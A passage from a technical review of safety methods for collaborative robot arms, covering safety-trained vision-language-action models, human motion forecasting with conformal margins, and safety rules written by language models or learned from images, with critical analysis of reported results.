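| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58 percent lower cost and a 3.85 percent higher success rate, which is an average gain of about three percentage points. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports further tests of SafeVLA's models and notes that cost can also be low because an episode ended before the robot reached its goal. Such early endings are unlikely to explain SafeVLA's lower cost, since its success rate rose.

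The improvement is large, but a limit on average cost still permits violations. Under a limit of one violation per hundred episodes, a robot may hit somebody once in every hundred. The average also does not show how the violations are spread across episodes. SafeVLA's cost of 0.372 on the pick-up task could mean one violation in 37 percent of episodes, or 37 violations in one episode out of a hundred. With a cost of 8.1 on the fetching task, every episode could have included a violation.

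Penalizing violations by λ also allows exceptions. If the reward for completing a task exceeds λ, a policy that breaks one rule to complete it scores better in training than one that gives up. Discounting further reduces the penalty for late violations. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts 5 percent as much as one at the start.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with the worst moment. Leaving out discounting, they define the value of a state s as

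V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t))

where ℓ is the safety margin. If the arm passes a hand with margins of 20, 15, −2 and 18 centimetres, the average is a comfortable 13, but the minimum is −2 and reveals the contact. A state with a negative V is one from which every policy eventually breaks the rule. During training, the VLA pursues the task only where a learned estimate says that safety can still be maintained, and elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. Over five navigation and manipulation environments, this reduced cost by a further 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

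V would give a hard limit if it were known exactly, but ShieldVLA learns V from finite data and from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns to camera images. Tayal and Nambi therefore report safety as a measured result. They deploy the trained VLA without a runtime filter.

Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs violations to learn from, which is acceptable in simulation but not next to a worker. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains a VLA on future costs that a video model predicts. The accuracy of those predictions limits how cautious the policy can be.

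### Which layer should carry the guarantee

Building safety into the model has improved task success more than refining the filter has. With the same filter and the same number of demonstrations, InteR-VLA raised π0.5's safe success on the drawer task from 5 to 90 percent, a far larger gain than any refinement to AEGIS achieved. The trained VLAs also need the filter to intervene less often. Without a filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every sponge trial after ordinary training, but in only 20 percent of trials after training on the diverse set and 35 percent after training on the multi set. Fewer interventions mean fewer halts and detours, which gives staff less reason to switch the filter off.

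The same experiment provides the strongest evidence for keeping an external filter. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter and used unfamiliar obstacles, the collision rate rose to 50 percent with the diverse set and 65 percent with the multi set, compared with zero for both when the filter was on. Hu and colleagues object more generally that safety learned through reinforcement learning has no explicit limit at runtime and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. Each new version of the model would also need new evidence, because retraining for another task might not preserve what the old version had learned about avoiding hands.

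The two positions conflict only if the guarantee is meant to depend partly on the training. Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, a developer can train the VLA in any of these ways without changing the bound on the risk. The training then affects only how much work the arm gets done, including how well it continues its task after an intervention.

This depends on the filter not being relaxed because the model was trained or constrained to fit it. An engineer might reduce the filter's margins because the new VLA already keeps its distance from people, or skip the runtime check for paths that a constrained sampler has certified. Either change would make the safety argument depend on the model again, and skipping the check would also make it depend on where the worker's hand was when planning began. Any margins calibrated on the old policy would also need checking again, as in Kushwaha and Biron's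 tests.

If the VLA alone would hit an obstacle in 20 percent of trials and the filter misses 1 percent of obstacles, the combined failure rate is 0.2 percent only if the failures are independent. They probably are not. π0.5 avoided unfamiliar obstacles least reliably, and a learned detector is also most likely to miss those. If the VLA and the filter share a camera, a badly lit glove could make both fail at once.

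## Predicting human motion to shorten stops and detours

SARA shield and PACS lose time because they are designed for the possibility that a worker's hand may move in any direction at 1.6 metres per second, although it usually travels to the next screw at a fraction of that speed. A model that predicts where the hand will go could prevent many stops. A wrong prediction wastes time if it only guides the planner, but somebody can get hurt if it also sets the safety margin.

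### Many futures from one movement

A worker's hand rising from the bench could be heading for either a bracket on the left or a screwdriver on the right. A predictor that gives a single answer may blend the two paths and place the hand in the middle, where it will not go. Generative predictors avoid this by producing several distinct possible paths from the same observed motion.

A diffusion predictor works like a diffusion policy but turns noise into a predicted path for the person. Starting from different noise produces another path. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to represent movements as short numerical codes. To predict a path, it draws a code at random and decodes it. A transformer is a network that relates each moment of a sequence to all the others. It can generate motion itself or serve as the network inside a diffusion model, as in the predictor TransFusion.

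The planner can then estimate the risk of a collision by counting the futures in which the hand crosses the arm's planned path. If the hand crosses it in 6 of 50 futures, the estimated risk is 12 percent, and the planner may choose a slightly longer path that the hand crosses in only one. This works for common movements, but a movement with a probability of 1 percent will be absent from all 50 futures about 60 percent of the time, even if the model has learned the probabilities perfectly.

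### A predictor for taking computers apart

*PrediFlow* (Tian, Zheng and Liang, 2025) tested such a model on recordings of a person and a robot arm dismantling desktop computers together. The person did the delicate work, while the arm fetched tools and took away parts. The recordings cover 32 complete disassemblies, each in a different order, and total more than two and a half hours. The researchers used 24 disassemblies for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The model predicts the next two seconds of motion from half a second of observed motion.

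PrediFlow predicts a person's motion in two stages. First, SwiftDiff, a diffusion model introduced in *Bayesian-Optimized One-Step Diffusion Model with Knowledge Distillation* (2024), produces rough predictions in only one denoising step. A second network then corrects each prediction using the recent motion of both the person and the robot. In one recorded scene where a person helps the robot arm remove a hard drive, SwiftDiff, which ignores the robot, predicted movements that would have collided with the arm, while PrediFlow's predictions went around it.

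The table compares PrediFlow with other predictors. Each predicted 50 possible motions at once, and the errors are average distances between the predicted motions and the person's actual motion over the two seconds.

| Predictor | Type | Time | Closest future | Median future | Farthest future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLow | VAE | 75 ms | 0.23 m | 0.73 m | 1.52 m |
| HumanMAC | Diffusion | 1,338 ms | 0.14 m | 0.25 m | 0.56 m |
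| TransFusion | Diffusion | 1,194 ms | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 0.56 m |
| SwiftDiff | One-step diffusion | 6 ms | 0.16 m | 0.25 m | 0.51 m |
| PrediFlow | SwiftDiff with correction | 12 ms | 0.16 m | 0.22 m | 0.37 m |

New motion data arrived every 16.7 milliseconds, so only SwiftDiff and PrediFlow could keep up. The correction helped most with the worst futures, which matters to a planner because a single wild prediction can block a path that is actually free. The errors are still large compared with the clearances at a bench, and they grow with time: at the end of the two seconds, PrediFlow's median future was 37 centimetres off. (The measure appears to combine all the joints of the body, so the error for the hand alone may be smaller.)

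Tian and colleagues did not use the predictions to steer the robot, so their results don't show how much time the model would save or how many collisions it would prevent.

### What a forecast does for the arm

Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, measured the effect on a robot. Their method, SCOPE, adds a small network to a diffusion predictor. The predictor outputs a few paths a person is likely to take, with a probability for each, and the added network surrounds each path with a tube that shows how far the person may stray from it.

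The width of the tube comes from the shape of the distribution that the diffusion model has learned. If p(y) is the probability density of a path y, then near a likely path

Λ = −∇² log p(y), and the covariance is Λ⁻¹

In one dimension, if shifting the predicted hand position by 3 centimetres lowers its likelihood by 39 percent, the standard deviation is 3 centimetres. If the same drop takes a shift of 10 centimetres, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres and the tube is wider. Computing these second derivatives is slow, so the added network learns them during training and then estimates them directly. In a simulation with pedestrians, the forecast and its tubes took 12.9 milliseconds to compute, including less than one millisecond for the tubes. Estimating the uncertainty by repeated sampling took up to seven times as long.

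The planner tries hundreds of random variations of the arm's next movements, simulates each, and gives more weight to those with a lower penalty. A high probability of entering a tube raises the penalty. Xue and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that moved a tomato from inside a shelf to the level above while a person reached for something nearby. The table gives the results of 30 trials per method. One trial could include both kinds of collision.

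| Forecast of the person | Task success | Hit the person | Hit the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| 64 sampled futures | 53% | 27% | 27% |
| 128 sampled futures | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| SCOPE | 70% | 10% | 13% |

Forecasting reduced the collisions with the person from 12 to 3, which is unlikely to be luck. SCOPE had 3 collisions compared with 8 for 64 sampled futures, but this advantage is less certain. Doubling the number of samples did not help. Xue and colleagues think this is because the extra samples improved the estimate of the uncertainty but delayed the arm's reaction.

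A much simpler forecast can provide a large part of the benefit. In the pedestrian simulation, with 12 people in a corridor, a mobile robot succeeded in 65 percent of runs without a forecast, 85 percent with a forecast that everyone would keep walking at a constant velocity, and 92 percent with SCOPE. SCOPE's advantage over the constant-velocity forecast may be larger for hands at a bench, which change direction more often than pedestrians do.

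Even with SCOPE, the arm hit the person in one trial out of ten. The planner uses the forecast only as a term in its cost function, so it can still choose a path through the person if the forecast is wrong or if every alternative has a higher total cost. A system like this still needs a safety layer.

### Forecasts that only guide planning

When a robot has a safety layer, the planner uses the forecast of human motion to choose a path. The safety layer then checks that path without using the forecast, assuming that the person's hand may move in any direction at 1.6 metres per second.

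For example, the arm may fetch a different part first because the worker is forecast to reach for the bracket. If the worker takes the screwdriver instead, the detour wastes perhaps half a second. If the arm's path is wrongly forecast to stay clear, the safety layer brakes the arm, as it would have without a forecast. Developers can replace the predictor without changing the safety argument, as they can with a VLA behind a sound gate.

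*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach called filter-aware planning, in which the planner also predicts what the safety filter will do. The planner can then avoid situations where an unlikely human movement would trigger an abrupt stop.

Several recent systems use forecasts for planning, though mostly in simulation. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares three predictors, including TransFusion, and reports collision-free arm movements in preliminary simulations. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human–Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT** (2025) uses a non-generative predictor to forecast the path of each of the person's joints, and its planner looks for a new robot path when the forecast collision risk exceeds a threshold. In 50 trials, the simulated robot always avoided the person by more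 than 25 centimetres. Finding a new path took up to two seconds, in which a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second could travel 3.2 metres, so this planner could not replace a protective stop.

Forecasts used only for planning cannot help much at close range. With the example values for speed and separation monitoring, an arm moving at 1 metre per second has to stay 1.09 metres away from a person. Almost every useful path at a shared bench is closer than that, so the safety layer slows the arm on those paths, however high the predicted probability that the worker's hand will stay where it is.

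### Forecasts that shrink the margin

Engineers who want more speed at close range can let the forecast into the safety layer itself. Most of the 1.09 metres is the 0.64 metres that a person could cover at 1.6 metres per second in the 0.4 seconds before the arm has stopped. If a predictor says that the person will move at only 0.4 metres per second, this distance becomes

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 m

The filter could then reduce the required separation from 1.09 to 0.61 metres, letting the person come 48 centimetres closer before it slows the arm. If the forecast is wrong, the person loses those 48 centimetres of protection.

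Suppose the worker is 61 centimetres away and suddenly lunges at 1.6 metres per second. The arm reacts after 0.1 seconds and then brakes as hard as before. If the measured positions are exact, the hand meets the arm about a quarter of a second after the lunge begins, while the arm is still moving at 0.5 metres per second. That is slightly faster than SARA shield would permit for a blunt tool hitting the hand in the earlier example, and five times the speed it would permit for an edge that could clamp the hand. Even if the system detects the mistake immediately, the arm is already too close to stop before the collision.

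In TR 5469's terms, the predictor is now part of the safety function, so its errors count as dangerous failures. In Wan and colleagues' bound, these errors would add to the state-estimation risk Γ.

A filter can at least account for the forecast's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that predicts the palm's future positions and a variance for each coordinate. The filter adjusts the margin between the hand and the last link of a six-joint arm according to this uncertainty. To make the tests repeatable, the researchers had a second robot move an artificial hand through the same motions each time. They also ran trials with human operators. They report far fewer and far less severe violations of the robot's safe space than with earlier barrier-function methods.

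This protects the worker when the network assigns high uncertainty to its prediction. If the prediction is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low, the margin is still too small, and this may happen just when the margin is needed. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) presents a predictor that takes the robot's motion into account, and reports that its errors remained higher for some collision-related actions with abrupt changes of movement. The average error over a day of routine assembly could be low even if the errors during such actions were large.

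### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction replaces the network's own estimate of its uncertainty with one based on its past errors. Engineers collect recordings that they did not use for training, run the predictor on them, and divide each error by the spread that the network predicted. They sort these ratios and choose one near the top of the list. With n recordings and a permitted miss rate of ε, the ratio q to choose is number

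⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 recordings and a miss rate of 5 percent, it is the 950th. If this ratio is 2.4 and the network predicts a spread of 3 centimetres for the worker's next movement, the filter draws a sphere with a radius of 7.2 centimetres around the predicted position. The promise is

P(the hand is inside the sphere) ≥ 1 − ε

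The proof does not depend on how the predictor works. If the new movement comes from the same source as the recordings, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent probability of falling among the lowest 950. The required condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the new movement in among the recorded ones does not change the probabilities.

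High coverage requires a lot of data. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recordings, because with fewer, the sorted list of ratios is too short to include the required rank.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all movements, so coverage can be much lower for a particular kind. If 96 percent of the worker's movements are ordinary reaches and 4 percent are sudden grabs, a predictor whose spheres contain 99 percent of the reaches and none of the grabs still covers about 95 percent of all movements.

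The method that Thumm, Frei and colleagues added to SARA shield shows both the benefit and the drawback. It predicts the motion of 13 body joints over the next 0.4 seconds and gives each joint a conformal sphere with a target coverage of 99.99 percent at each of 10 time steps. The table compares these spheres with three alternatives on the same recordings. The second column of figures gives the share of forecasts in which at least one joint was outside its sphere at any step. For the last column, the researchers placed the failed forecasts at random around a simulated robot, 265 billion times for each method, and counted the dangerous failures.

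| How the method sets the spheres | Median volume | Forecasts with a miss | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2.0 m/s in every direction | 0.69 m³ | 0.29% | 0 |
| Conformal, separately for each joint and step | 0.09 m³ | 1.30% | 4 |
| Conformal, for the whole forecast at once | 0.41 m³ | 0.05% | 0 |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.01 m³ | 18% | 24,722 |

Using the network's own uncertainty without calibration caused thousands of times as many dangerous failures. Calibrating each joint and step separately reduced the typical sphere's radius from the worst-case 55 centimetres to 28, making its volume 7.6 times smaller. But a forecast contains 130 spheres, any of which can miss, so about one forecast in 77 contained a miss. Calibrating the whole forecast at once produced fewer misses than the worst-case method, although its largest spheres were about twice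 as big as the largest worst-case ones.

At 250 checks per second, a miss rate of 1.3 percent means thousands of missed forecasts an hour. Most of these happened when the arm could not hit anyone, because the person was in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for a worker who is always in the path would be about 26 times as high, or 2.5 dangerous failures per hundred thousand hours, which is far too high for performance level d.

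The recordings also provide limited evidence of how well the predictions would work in a factory. Calibration used half of one person's recordings, and testing used recordings of one other person. The spheres missed individual joints 1.6 times as often as the target allowed, possibly because the two people moved differently.

A separate monitor checks for images and movements unlike the training data. When it finds any, the system reuses its previous forecast for that moment. This kept the robot working more smoothly, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to reused forecasts. The full calculation took 66 milliseconds, over half of it for checking the images. A hand moving at 2.0 metres per second travels 13 centimetres in that time. In a trial, a real Franka arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of attempts.

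### When people react to the robot

Exchangeability is hard to maintain because people respond to what the robot does. Thumm, Frei and colleagues added the robot in simulation after recording people's movements, so those people could not respond to it. A worker beside a real arm may pull back when it approaches, lean in to see past it, or hurry to finish before it arrives.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) raises the same objection to fixed margins as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, that a new robot plan changes how people move and the guarantee no longer holds. Shrinking the margin makes this almost unavoidable, because the smaller margin is meant to let the arm move faster and closer to people than it did in the recordings used to justify that margin.

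Adaptive conformal prediction updates the calibration data and the permitted miss rate during operation. The method suits slow changes, but it corrects a margin that is too small only after movements have exceeded it, which is risky beside a moving arm. The crowd-navigation method instead simulates how people would react to each plan, recalculates the margins, and refines the plan to match. Its guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

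### Acting on a belief about the person

Hu tries to make the filter itself aware of how reliable its inference is. In the simulation with the car, the two hypotheses are a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, and a Segway rider, who can reach 8. The filter keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it as the person moves. It then protects against a set of possible movements

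Û(b) = all movements possible under any hypothesis θ with b(θ) ≥ ε_θ

where b(θ) is the current probability of the hypothesis and ε_θ is a threshold, 0.2 in the example with the Segway. While both hypotheses are above the threshold, the car allows for the faster one. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the filter ignores it and the car can move more freely. The filter also plans ahead for what it will learn, so it need not behave as though its present uncertainty will last forever.

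In 1,000 simulated runs against an adversary that had learned to cause accidents, this filter kept the car safe 94.3 percent of the time, and the car completed its task in 99.8 percent of runs. With a filter that had no beliefs, the figures were 77.7 and 37.6 percent. Surprisingly, this more cautious filter was also less safe. Both filters are neural networks that approximate an exact worst-case calculation, so neither has that calculation's guarantee.

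The belief-based filter is safe in theory as long as the person's actual movement always stays within the set Û. Hu tested what happens when it falls outside. The inference failed in 475 of 20,000 simulated runs, and 338 of those (71 percent) ended unsafely. Among the remaining runs, only 100 were unsafe, about half a percent. The car's safety therefore depended largely on judging the person correctly.

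Hu's remedy is to use the filter only where its inference is likely to work. At the start of an encounter, a separate classifier predicts whether the inference will hold throughout. If not, the system does not rely on the belief-based filter and can switch to a more cautious one. The classifier rejected just under 5 percent of situations. In 20,000 new runs within the trusted situations, unsafe outcomes fell from 438 to 107, which raised the certified safety level from 97.34 to 99.21 percent. Wrong inference still accounted for 101 of the 107.

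This is a sensible design for a robot arm too. At the bench, the cautious filter could be SARA shield, which uses worst-case reachable sets, so uncertainty about the worker would only slow the robot down. A confident but wrong judgement could still cause an injury, and the certificate allows for up to one unsafe encounter in 127. That rate applies to a determined adversary, and an ordinary colleague should be much easier to handle. The certificate also assumes that the filter's interventions do not change how people behave, an assumption that also weakens conformal margins.

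### How far to trust the reported gains

Khan and colleagues are more optimistic about generative prediction in their review of 103 studies. They report that 24 used physical robots, 55 used simulation, and 24 were conceptual, with no quantitative validation. They later count 79 studies that relied mainly on simulation, which appears to combine the 55 simulation studies with the 24 conceptual ones. It is unclear why the conceptual studies were included, since the review's criteria exclude theoretical work without implementation or analysis.

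The most prominent result is a 25 to 40 percent reduction, which the review describes first as fewer predicted collisions and then as fewer near-misses. For the collision figure, it cites a paper whose title is about language models and knowledge graphs and doesn't mention motion prediction.

The review also makes a more specific claim, that diffusion forecasts combined with a control barrier function reduced near-misses by 32 percent. Its text cites reference 39 for this, but also uses that number for PRISMA, the standard procedure for systematic reviews, and its tables use it for a study of spoken-language instructions. For the 32 percent, the tables cite reference 36, which is a survey according to its title. They describe an experiment in which 18 people assembled parts beside a UR5 arm, and define a near-miss as a distance of less than half a metre. The experiment would be valuable evidence,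 but neither citation clearly identifies it. Until someone identifies it, the 30 trials per method by Xue and colleagues are better evidence than the review's percentages.

The review's claim that TransFusion predicts human motion in real time also conflicts with later measurements. Tian, Zheng and Liang, who developed TransFusion, found that it took 1.19 seconds to predict 50 possible futures, about 70 times the time available in their set-up.

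Khan and colleagues also write that diffusion forecasts directly support speed and separation monitoring, because the required distance depends on the robot's stopping time and on predictions of the person's speed. However, a forecast does not make the robot stop faster, and only a measured speed, not a predicted one, can replace the speed that ISO/TS 15066 assumes for the person.

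## Safety rules written or learned by models

SARA shield, PACS and AEGIS would all let an arm carry a full cup of coffee 30 centimetres above an open laptop. The arm touches nothing and nobody is near it, but a spill would ruin the laptop. Distance and speed limits also don't stop an arm from pointing a knife at a person, or from spilling an open bag of sweets by lifting it by the wrong end.

A deterministic layer enforces only the rules it has, so even a provably correct one can enforce the wrong rules. If no rule forbids holding full cups above electronics, the arm can spill one on a laptop without breaking a rule, and Wan and colleagues' theorem still holds.

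Engineers would struggle to write all the missing rules by hand, because the rules depend on what the arm is holding and what is on the bench. Researchers have started to let models write or learn them instead. A bad rule can do more harm if the model changes it while the arm moves, because a person can't review it first, as they could a rule written once at design time. It can also do more harm if it can loosen a limit that already protects someone.

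### From a written standard to a formula

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, a different team from the one behind InteR-VLA, use a large language model (LLM) only at design time. Their prompt tells the LLM to act as a senior functional safety expert, refers it to ISO 13849-1, and describes the workplace. From the answer, a program extracts the greatest relative speed of person and robot (v_max), the delay between image and stop signal (T_stop), the braking distance (d_brake), and the required fault detection. It puts the first three into a rule for the measured distance d:

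d ≥ v_max T_stop + 1.5 d_brake

The procedure aborts if the fault-detection requirements do not fit category 3, a type of design in which no single fault disables the safety function. Engineers are supposed to verify the result. At runtime, two small computers check the inequality against camera images without using the LLM.

The rule is precise, but it gives too short a distance. In the earlier example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. With the longest delay that Huang and colleagues measured, 58 milliseconds, their rule requires 38 centimetres. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 requires 78 centimetres with the same delay, even without its allowances for reach and measurement error. The new rule leaves out the 48 centimetres that the person covers while the arm brakes. It adds half the braking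 distance again, but that makes up for only 7.5 centimetres. The person and the arm would meet while the arm was still moving at about 0.7 metres per second. The system also slows the arm in a warning zone outside the stopping distance, which would reduce the impact, but the rule itself does not guarantee a stop before contact.

The choice of source may explain the omission, since ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of control systems, not separation distances. The LLM's output is a single line of algebra, so an engineer can check it against the right standard and correct it before the arm moves.

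Without that review, a wrong value could loosen the limit. If the LLM returned a v_max of 1 metre per second instead of 2.6, the required distance would shrink from 38 to 28 centimetres. The automatic check would not detect the error, because it covers only the fault-tolerance requirements.

Other projects translate rules unrelated to distance. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not meet, into checks that pass, modify or block a robot's action. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026), an initial study of a driving subsystem, had LLMs revise safety rules within a formal grammar so that software could read the result. Such translations still need review, because the grammar did not make the rules safe and some revisions were overly cautious or lacked sufficient evidence.

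### What "ISO-compliant" means here

The distance rule runs on two identical computers, each with its own memory, power supply and watchdog timer. Both process the camera images and issue safety signals independently. They exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, and each measures the other's supply voltage. Each also discards old images so that it always works on the latest one.

Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay from image to safety signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest delay measured was 58 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues call the worst case. A longer delay could still occur; the longest times of the three processing stages add up to 76 milliseconds. The software orders an emergency stop whenever a cycle exceeds its time limit.

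They also injected faults. The system detected a hung neural processor in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds and a missing heartbeat in 52 milliseconds. A sensor fault took two seconds to detect, because the designers had set a long threshold to ignore brief noise. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. The second computer is meant to keep protecting people during this delay and the 40-second restart, but it does not help if both computers run the same detector and that detector misses a person. The tests measured how quickly the detector responds, but not how often it misses people.

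The term "ISO-compliant" in the paper's full title describes a design goal for this architecture. The layout follows category 3 and is intended to reach performance level d. The paper gives no rate of dangerous failures, and its conclusion offers a practical path "rather than claiming full certification".

The system also still relies only on distance, although the main motivation for it was to go beyond that. Huang and colleagues want it to recognise objects that do not belong in the workspace and dangerous behaviour such as a sudden fall. They tested these two functions on a separate workstation, and the average scores were 0.68 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The score on one of the six datasets was 0.45.

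### Common-sense rules for one scene

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address the case of the cup and the laptop. Their system combines 50 to 200 camera images into a 3D map of labelled objects. It then queries the LLM GPT-4o about the item in the gripper and each object on the map: whether any of 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" or "around", would be unsafe, whether the arm should be more cautious near the object, and whether the gripper may rotate. The system repeats the spatial questions and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, the result is "above" as an unsafe relationship, "caution" and "constrained rotation".

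Ordinary code turns these answers into constraints for a barrier-function filter like the one in AEGIS. For "above", the code copies the laptop's 3D points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points, creating a forbidden column over the laptop. In the experiment on caution, the cautious setting cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter. The filter penalizes rotation rather than strictly limiting it, and weighs the penalty against following the original command, because a strict limit might leave no admissible command.

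The filter runs 45 times a second, but the system uses the LLM only when preparing for a scene and a held object. A person could read the rules then, though the method doesn't require it. The scenes were static apart from what the arm moved, so a laptop that someone put down later would have no rule.

On a benchmark of more than 50 rules, the LLM produced 99 percent of the required rules, and 60 percent of the rules it produced were correct. When it had to produce all the rules in one answer, those figures fell to 78 and 29 percent. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the LLM was accurate enough, apparently using the same data, so it may do worse on new scenes. Even at 99 percent, about one scene in ten would be missing at least one rule if each scene needed ten rules and the omissions were independent.

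An omitted rule is hard to notice. In 40 teleoperated runs per method, a filter with only geometric limits allowed violations of the constraints in up to 65 percent of time steps, depending on the scene and object, while the filter with the LLM's rules allowed none. But this count uses the rules that the LLM wrote, so if it had left out the rule against moving the cup above the laptop, the cup could have crossed the laptop without adding to the total. The count also excludes tilting. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75 percent lower with the cup than with a dry sponge, but a cup can also spill when it tilts slowly.

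The filter also worked with diffusion policies. In kitchen tests, it stopped them from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter does not have to slow work down. In a user study, people who steered the arm completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter on and 120 without it.

A wrong answer from the LLM cannot loosen the collision limits, which are separate constraints in the same calculation. The LLM's answers can only add forbidden regions, slow the approach or discourage rotation.

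But the LLM can only choose among these kinds of rule, and none of them covers a blade that points at someone. "Constrained rotation" favours the orientation the knife had when the gripper picked it up. If the blade faced the worker at that moment, the filter would tend to keep it pointing that way.

People can also state the rules themselves. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language module to turn instructions for mobile robots, such as a nurse's request to be quiet around a patient's bed, into predefined types of constraint, and a separate filter enforces those constraints. The module does not have to identify the hazard, because the person giving the instruction has done so, but it may still misinterpret the request.

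### Learning the rule from images

The rule "do not spill the sweets" cannot be expressed as a simple region of space, because spilling depends on how the bag folds and where the gripper holds it. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) therefore learn the rule from camera images that people have labelled as failed or safe. A learned world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with the arm's actions.

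A first learned function, ℓ(z), is positive for safe images and negative for failures. It can recognise a spill but not prevent one, so reinforcement learning inside the world model trains a second function. Leaving out discounting,

Q(z, a) ≈ the lowest ℓ ahead if the arm takes action a now and then acts as safely as it can

If V(z) is the score of the action that a learned safety policy would choose, the filter looks for the action closest to the diffusion policy's proposal that satisfies

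Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε)

where ε is a small reserve for learning errors. With α at 0.85, ε at 0.05 and V at 0.45, an action needs a score of at least 0.39. The safety score can thus fall only gradually, as with any barrier function.

Earlier filters of this kind switched abruptly to the safety policy, but two changes in training made gradual correction possible. An ordinary classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed", which gives the filter hardly any warning. Nakamura and colleagues therefore added a penalty on steep changes, which reduced the largest jumps in ℓ by 86 percent in a simulated driving task. They also trained Q on both task-oriented and cautious motions, because the filter has to evaluate both. Without the task-oriented motions, the arm spilled the sweets in 20 percent of trials in a separate lifting test.

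In the main experiment, a diffusion policy controlled a Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The policy had learned from both good and bad demonstrations. The table covers 60 trials per method, from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Latent barrier function, no penalty on steep changes | 0% | 62% | 38% |
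| Latent barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but the full method completed more tasks. It stalled only from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed the diffusion policy into unfamiliar states. Even with no spills in sixty trials, the true spill rate could be nearly 5 percent.

The filter scores 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds because it evaluates Q directly. When it instead ran the world model for every candidate, 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds and 50 exceeded the graphics card's memory.

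Searching this many candidates raises the same problem as retrying until something passes. Q is a learned test that sometimes errs, and the filter executes the passing candidate closest to a proposal that may be unsafe. If Q overrates a few dangerous actions near the proposal, the search is likely to find them. Q probably makes the same errors on similar actions, so the risk is smaller than if each test erred independently, but nobody has bounded it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee.

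An engineer cannot review this learned rule by reading it, because it exists only as the parameters of several networks that act throughout the motion. If the people who labelled the images marked spills but not torn bags, the filter has not been trained to prevent tearing.

### Hazards that the model never represents

A learned safety filter can fail when its camera cannot show the hazard, even if its training labels are correct. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a filter that was supposed to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72 degrees Celsius. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with a colour and an infrared camera, but failed in 85 percent of trials with the colour camera alone. In a second test, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The colour-only model estimated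 the probability of a spill at below 20 percent for more than half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake once. Using the extra sensors during training also made a colour-only robot safer, although more cautious.

A model can also discard information about a hazard that the camera shows clearly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that had to travel through a maze without touching the walls or a movable block. They built three learned filters and used conformal calibration to set each one to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions. The filters differed in where safety labels entered training.

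| What the safety labels trained | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on a finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| The world model itself | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate image encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

The first filter's failure is not apparent from the overall rate because most hazards involved walls, which the filter could judge from the ball's position. Mootz and colleagues then tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter had not learned to account for the block, so it gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It refused the action in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116.

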